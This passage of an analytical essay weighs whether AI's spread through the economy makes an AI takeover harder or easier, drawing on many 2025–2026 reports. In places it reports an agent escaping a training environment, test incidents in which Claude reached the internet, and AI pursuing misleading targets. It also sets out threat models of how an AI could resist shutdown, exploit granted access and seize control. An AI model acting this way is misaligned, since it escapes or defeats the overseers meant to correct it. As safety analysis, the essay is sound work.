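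But all these incidents happened during testing, so the harm reached outside organizations before anyone had deployed the agents to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of deployment, but that would make their claim about when risks arise true almost by definition.

Someone also has to notice a fault when it occurs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No human team could read that many transcripts, but a model may overlook faults that it shares with the model under review. Human error also contributed to the incidents. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without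 internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Pressure for fixes also has limits. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Legal liability can't fully correct this when the worst outcomes are at stake. Anthropic's cash equals about nine hours of world output, so it could never pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court to order payment after a successful takeover.

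Learning from use requires many users doing varied work, but they expose as many faults whether or not they depend on AI. Dependence gives customers more reason to demand fixes, though it also weakens their threat to leave.

### Faults that appear only in capable models

More use doesn't help if f is zero until a model becomes capable enough to cause serious harm. A model that would seize control if it could may behave well in billions of conversations because none of them gives it a realistic opportunity. Its successor might have the same tendency and the ability to act on it.

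One outside review suggests that developers cannot yet rely much on what they have learned. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assess the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals people did not intend. The three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

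By then ChatGPT had been available for more than three and a half years. If mass use had already taught developers how to make capable models safe, METR should have been able to credit safeguards and training more. But the review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it mostly reflects what the company could demonstrate. Anthropic may have learned a great deal from that use about everyday faults that have little to do with catastrophe.

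*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the models' limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models. A year later, after far more use, Anthropic rated the risk "low". The two ratings may not use exactly the same scale, but they don't suggest that experience reduced the risk faster than new capabilities increased it.

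Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Faster change would leave developers less time to learn from models whose mistakes are still harmless. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the possibility of AI rapidly improving AI makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

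Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it suitable goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They expect slow adoption because organizations change slowly, and they expect AI to remain safe because they think controlling it is not especially hard. Slow adoption would give people more time to learn, but it isn't evidence that the control methods will work on a much more capable model.

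### Many models instead of one

A fleet that serves many customers probably runs several companies' models. Even OpenAI, the largest user at the end of 2025, used only about a tenth of the running fleet. If its models had turned against people and seized every chip OpenAI used, other companies could have used their own models to detect the takeover attempt and defend against it.

Customers' spending is more concentrated than the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than half of generative AI revenue. Thousands of companies that use the same model may face the same fault at once. Different developers' models can also share faults, because developers train them on much of the same text and copy one another's successful methods.

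A simple calculation shows how much shared faults matter. Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of joining a takeover attempt, independently of one another. The chance that all five join is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Now add a 2% chance of a shared fault that makes all five join. If c is the chance of the shared fault and q is each model's separate chance,

P(all join) = c + (1 − c)q^5 ≈ 2%.

That is about 2,000 times higher, and adding a sixth model with the same shared fault would barely reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why five similar models may offer little more protection than one.

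Even if AI models are very different from each other, that protects people only if the other models can stop one that turns hostile. Stopping it is harder if one developer's chips are enough for a takeover.

Competition between AI developers matters more than economic embedding in making takeover harder. Google, Meta and SpaceX could pay for rival models before many customers depended on those models. Strong demand may keep more developers in business, but an economy that relies heavily on AI could also settle on a single supplier.

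### Defensive tools and informed institutions

A society that has used AI for years should have more people who know how it fails and better tools for responding to an attack, but these advantages don't come automatically. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labor market slowly, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he is much more worried than they are about its dangers, partly because new abilities can surprise even the developers.

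Kapoor and Narayanan respond to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They concede that attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand harm and recover. They prefer resilience to strict limits on who can have powerful models because one technical breakthrough could defeat the limits, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society.

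The argument's main precedent is cybersecurity. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that automatically search for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited from these programs more than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

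Kapoor and Narayanan suggest similar measures for biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker with instructions still has to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skill, so these measures work whether the instructions come from an AI or a textbook.

The precedent also shows how painful the transition can be. Before the defenses improved, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still have weak defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has done too little, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan was more optimistic in slides for a World Bank conference, where he judged that the world had work to do on catastrophic risks but was on track.

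Total spending on AI is a poor measure of this preparedness because a small fraction of customers, mainly in software development, do most of the spending. AI revenue could pass 1% of world output while many hospitals still had no one who could use AI to find flaws in their systems.

The cybersecurity precedent also mostly concerns human attackers. In a takeover attempt, the attacker might be the same model that hospitals and banks use for defense. Using a different developer's model for monitoring would reduce that danger, provided it did not share the fault that made the first model hostile.

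Preparedness depends more on time and deliberate investment than on embedding AI in the economy. Widespread use of AI gives defenders practice and trained staff, but a government could screen orders for biological materials even if the economy hardly used AI.

### Absorbing a sudden workforce

In his argument from numbers, Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of human-level copies around 2036. Probably no one could put so many new workers to use quickly. A trading company that suddenly gained a million skilled employees would have to decide what each should do, in what order, and who would check the results. If each manager can oversee ten subordinates, 100 million copies need about 11 million managers in eight layers.

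Office work is also only part of getting something useful done. A new machine needs prototypes, parts and a factory, and a new drug needs trials and approval. These steps could take longer than the first developer's lead, which might last only six months to two years before competitors had similar systems.

There are ways around these delays. Scientific research may be easier to divide among many workers than the business of a bank or trading company. More capable copies could also manage the others. If people filled only the top three layers of management, 111 of them would oversee the whole workforce, relying almost entirely on reports from AI managers. Rival governments might skip the commercial route and use the copies for surveillance or drones, which need simpler management than research teams. Governments that fear attack could also build fortified AI sites with their own power supplies,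 where a hostile AI would be hardest to shut down.

Companies' slowness to adopt new AI gives some protection against a takeover, but that protection weakens as AI becomes embedded in the economy. A company that already hands work to thousands of AI agents can replace them with a better model fairly quickly, whereas one with no experience has to redesign its work first. Slow adoption also delays useful work more than it delays a takeover, since a hostile AI doesn't need every copy to have a productive job.

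### AI's dependence on human labor

AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. A takeover that wrecked the economy would also cut off spare parts and new chips, so an AI trying to keep running would have a reason to avoid causing that damage. If chips last about five years, an AI that could keep the power on but couldn't make replacements would lose most of its hardware within that time.

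In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep growing if every human died. It would have to run power plants, mines, chip factories and the robots that maintain them. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

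They disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks poor control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough and expects frequent breakdowns to make them too expensive. He once thought a company's sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere, but six years later they still weren't, even though the technology worked.

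Building enough robots could by itself take more than a decade. If manufacturers made 10,000 adequate humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 1 million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. That fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots. Cotra also considers a faster route, in which very capable AI invents tiny self-replicating machines and needs far fewer robots.

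The other difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

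None of this protection depends on AI being embedded in the economy. An AI fleet that investors or a government paid for needs electricians and chip engineers just as much as one that serves customers. Embedding may even shorten the time that AI depends on these workers, because strong demand for AI gives companies more reason to automate chip production. This safeguard also weakens over time, although more time helps people learn about AI and prepare for attacks.

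An AI could also need human labor without needing human consent, since it could pay, deceive or threaten people. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the important decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He believes it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. An AI that still needed workers would have a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge, so dependence on labor is a stronger safeguard against human extinction than against takeover.

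## How economic embedding could make takeover easier

A dangerous AI system would be harder to switch off if the economy relied on AI to run hospitals, payments and factories than if it barely used AI. A shutdown would do serious damage, and the people with most to lose would resist it. A hostile AI that was already part of the economy would also start with access that an isolated one would have to seize. People could lose control of their institutions gradually, too, without any AI trying to take it.

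### The cost of switching AI off

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. Sourbut's answer, in *Can’t we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down:

- Rapidity: it gains power too fast for anyone to react.
- Imperceptibility: nobody notices its power or its harmful aims in time.
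- Robustness: no single failure stops it.
- Dependence: people benefit from keeping it running.
- Defence: it can act against anyone who tries to stop it.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows.

Any one of these can be enough. Embedding adds to robustness, because customers pay for services that keep working when a data center loses power, but it mainly increases dependence. The damage from a shutdown gives everyone a reason to hesitate, and it gives the particular people who would be harmed a reason to block the shutdown. Sourbut compares such systems to banks that are too big to fail. The collapse of a very large bank would hurt depositors, borrowers and other banks, so governments tend to rescue it even when its own bad decisions caused the trouble.

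A simple rule shows how rising costs discourage a shutdown. Let p be the probability that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when

p > C/H.

If each dollar of lost AI services reduces output by $10, the cost of a week's shutdown rises from about $38 billion in late 2026 to about $240 billion once AI revenue reaches 1% of world output. For a shutdown that would prevent $10 trillion of harm, the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from about 0.4% to 2.4%. A much smaller probability would justify a shutdown to prevent human extinction, which would be a far greater harm. But people would have to agree on the probability, and those who would lose most from a shutdown would have the strongest incentive to doubt warnings of harm.

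It is also unclear who would decide on a shutdown. Suppose a worldwide shutdown needs the consent of ten governments and companies, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, there is only a 35% chance that all ten agree.

*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay by one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a coordinated AI shutdown is unrealistic. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for voluntarily dimming its lights for one minute. A coordinated AI shutdown would also require other countries to cooperate and people to believe in a disputed threat.

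A tribute is a weak reason to risk lives, though, so the case is little evidence of what people would do in an emergency. In early 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks to slow COVID-19, at enormous economic cost. But people were already visibly dying of the disease by then, and an AI takeover might not produce such clear evidence in time.

Planning could make a shutdown much less harmful. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 200 lives a week with AI and 100 without it, so removing the AI would lead to 100 more deaths a week. If the hospital could return to an older model that saves 190, there would be only 10 more deaths. Operators could also shut AI down in stages. If the uses that can wait a week take up 80% of the chips but account for only 20% of the economic loss, stopping those first would cost $48 billion, compared with $240 billion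 for stopping everything at once.

These plans have weaknesses. An older model may share the newer one's fault, and one developer's chips may be enough for a takeover even if most of the fleet is off. Governments may also abandon a plan under pressure. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks prepare for an orderly failure. But when Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead of using the plan they had prepared.

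A model is easier to stop before anyone relies on it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but customers did not lose anything they were using.

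High shutdown costs would aid a gradual takeover most, because people would have to keep deciding whether to accept growing losses while the evidence remained ambiguous. They would also aid a sudden takeover if a few days of hesitation were enough for it to succeed.

### Access that people have already granted

In Karnofsky's scenario, an escaped AI has to break into servers, earn money and find human allies, whereas an embedded AI may already have accounts, money to spend and permission to change software. MIRI expects people to "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", because each grant of access brings an immediate benefit. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's AI cut the energy Google used to cool its servers by 40%. Companies soon treat such savings as normal and give access to whichever model performs best, so the most capable model, potentially also the most dangerous, tends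 to get the most access.

By late 2026, companies and consumers had given AI a great deal of access. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* lists Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots among a series of new digital assistants. Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

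Each user grants only a little access, but that access adds up when one model serves many people. If 10 million people each let an assistant spend up to $100 without asking, the model behind the assistants could spend $1 billion. A limit that protects each user well may therefore do little to protect society from a fault that affects every copy of the model.

Companies and users can limit an AI's permissions and revoke them. An assistant that books travel doesn't need access to medical records, and its permission to spend money can expire after each trip. Banks and payment companies can also cap the total spending of all copies of a model, and the developer can suspend every account at once. An embedded AI is easier to control in this respect than an escaped copy on rented servers, because organizations can withdraw its permissions.

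Competition may discourage such limits. The MIRI essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AI. At one, staff review each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI blindly. If a review takes five minutes, one reviewer can approve 96 trades in an eight-hour day, while the other firm can make thousands. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the firm that skips review earns much more.

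But firms can automate some checks and have people review only the exceptions. For example, ordinary software can block any trade above a set size within a fraction of a second. Regulators can require every firm to use such limits, so that careful firms don't lose business to careless ones. The limits would be better at catching large, obvious misuse than many small actions that each look reasonable.

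Existing access mainly helps a sudden takeover, because the AI could skip the slow and conspicuous work of gaining it.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control even if no AI planned it. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems need human work. Voters and consumers also steer them deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always existed.

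About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them.

If output triples while labor's share of income falls from 60% to 20%, workers earn as much in total as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this falling share relative disempowerment, and rapid growth could hide it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

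Those businesses might still have customers. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect people. Demand from paying customers could then keep the fleet growing even though few of them were human.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. This limit on destructive ideologies would weaken if AI systems created ideas and passed them on to one another.

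Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and citizens can strike or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that also used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage to one system, such as the economy, can spread to others, such as the government, even though each might be expected to correct the others. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on the government for that income and it no longer needs their taxes. Companies that replace workers can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

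No AI has to deceive anyone or disobey an instruction for this to happen. Each company and government automates because it would otherwise fall behind, and each decision may make sense on its own.

Economic embedding is the extent to which people depend on AI. Gradual disempowerment also requires institutions to need people less. An economy could depend heavily on AI while people kept their bargaining power, as long as AI did not replace most of their work. Factories, for example, have relied on electricity for a century and still need workers.

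### Criticisms and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI could disempower people gradually. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz writes that Cowen assumes people will own and therefore control every AI, and that any threat must come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act autonomously because this works better, and that gradual disempowerment requires no more coordination than people manage today. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, so this may not be the fairest account of Cowen's view.

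A related objection is that a few people would gain power, rather than everyone losing it. Shareholders would still own the AI companies and could spend the profits as they liked. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors replied that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that much of the harm would come from competition rather than from decisions any owner could recognize as bad. That explains how owners could fail to prevent harm, but not how they would all lose their wealth. Rule by a small group of owners seems at least as likely as the loss of all human control, and it would still leave most people without influence.

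David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings kept their titles but lost most of their power. Ownership and legal authority may therefore not protect a group's influence. But many aristocrats went on living well, so the comparison is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

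Rentier states offer similarly mixed evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide many services but give citizens little say over policy. These two countries show that people can lose influence, or never gain it, without becoming destitute.

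*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, points out that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could tax successful AI companies and give the money to workers who lost their jobs. The 2026 American midterms support this reply, since voters angry about data centers helped elect politicians who promised to restrict their construction. But those voters still had jobs and paid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how much a vote would be worth once the government no longer needed people's work or taxes.

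*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several gradual scenarios and criticizes two of them. The assumption is open to doubt because AI companies still need investment, building permits and a functioning society. Mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt all of these long before AI could manage without people.

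Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected in a Harvard lecture that people who expected AI to displace humans would probably have predicted far more joblessness by now, had they known what AI could do in 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports that he conceded autonomous AI companies might yet beat human competitors.

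The healthy labor market is stronger evidence against rapid displacement than against gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI automates the early tasks and collapse shortly before it can do every task. Good wages in 2026 therefore do not rule out either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier warning sign. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win while their human members defer to AI against their own values, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want, even though people still do it.

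Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value of the use it forbids. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

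### Measurable goals and sudden breakdowns

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual loss of control that could end suddenly. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A police force judged on reported crime, for example, could use AI to reduce reports without reducing crime. If companies and governments became better at pursuing such targets, official figures would improve while people became less able to understand what was happening and correct it.

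Christiano also warns that training AI systems might produce patterns of behavior that expand their own influence, much as competition in an economy or an ecosystem does. In a passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he says these patterns could come to dominate a system and "cause sudden breakdowns". Embedding would make a breakdown worse, because the same AI would be running many services.

Ordinary safeguards help people detect misleading targets. Auditors can compare reported crime with surveys of victims, and voters can notice that their streets feel no safer. These checks work as long as the information comes from sources the AI doesn't control. If AI is deeply embedded in the economy, it might also run the surveys and write the news.

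### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that once AI makes a life-saving decision better than any person, insisting that a person make it would cause avoidable deaths.

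Mills quoted Amodei's February remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

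In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The accusation has some merit, because all these companies, including Anthropic, sell increasingly autonomous AI.

Amodei's distinction helps guard against an open transfer of political power, but it helps less against gradual disempowerment, which can happen one task at a time. A minister may keep the legal right to decide while AI collects the evidence, drafts the law and predicts its effects. Willingly handing over a decision is not in itself a takeover, but it becomes part of one if people later want the decision back and no longer have the skills, information or power to reclaim it.

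Five days after Mills's report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

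Limits on how capable AI can become would do more to prevent a sudden takeover than a gradual one, because companies could still use permitted models to replace workers, officials and soldiers. Those models would only need to be cheaper than people and good enough at the job, not superintelligent.
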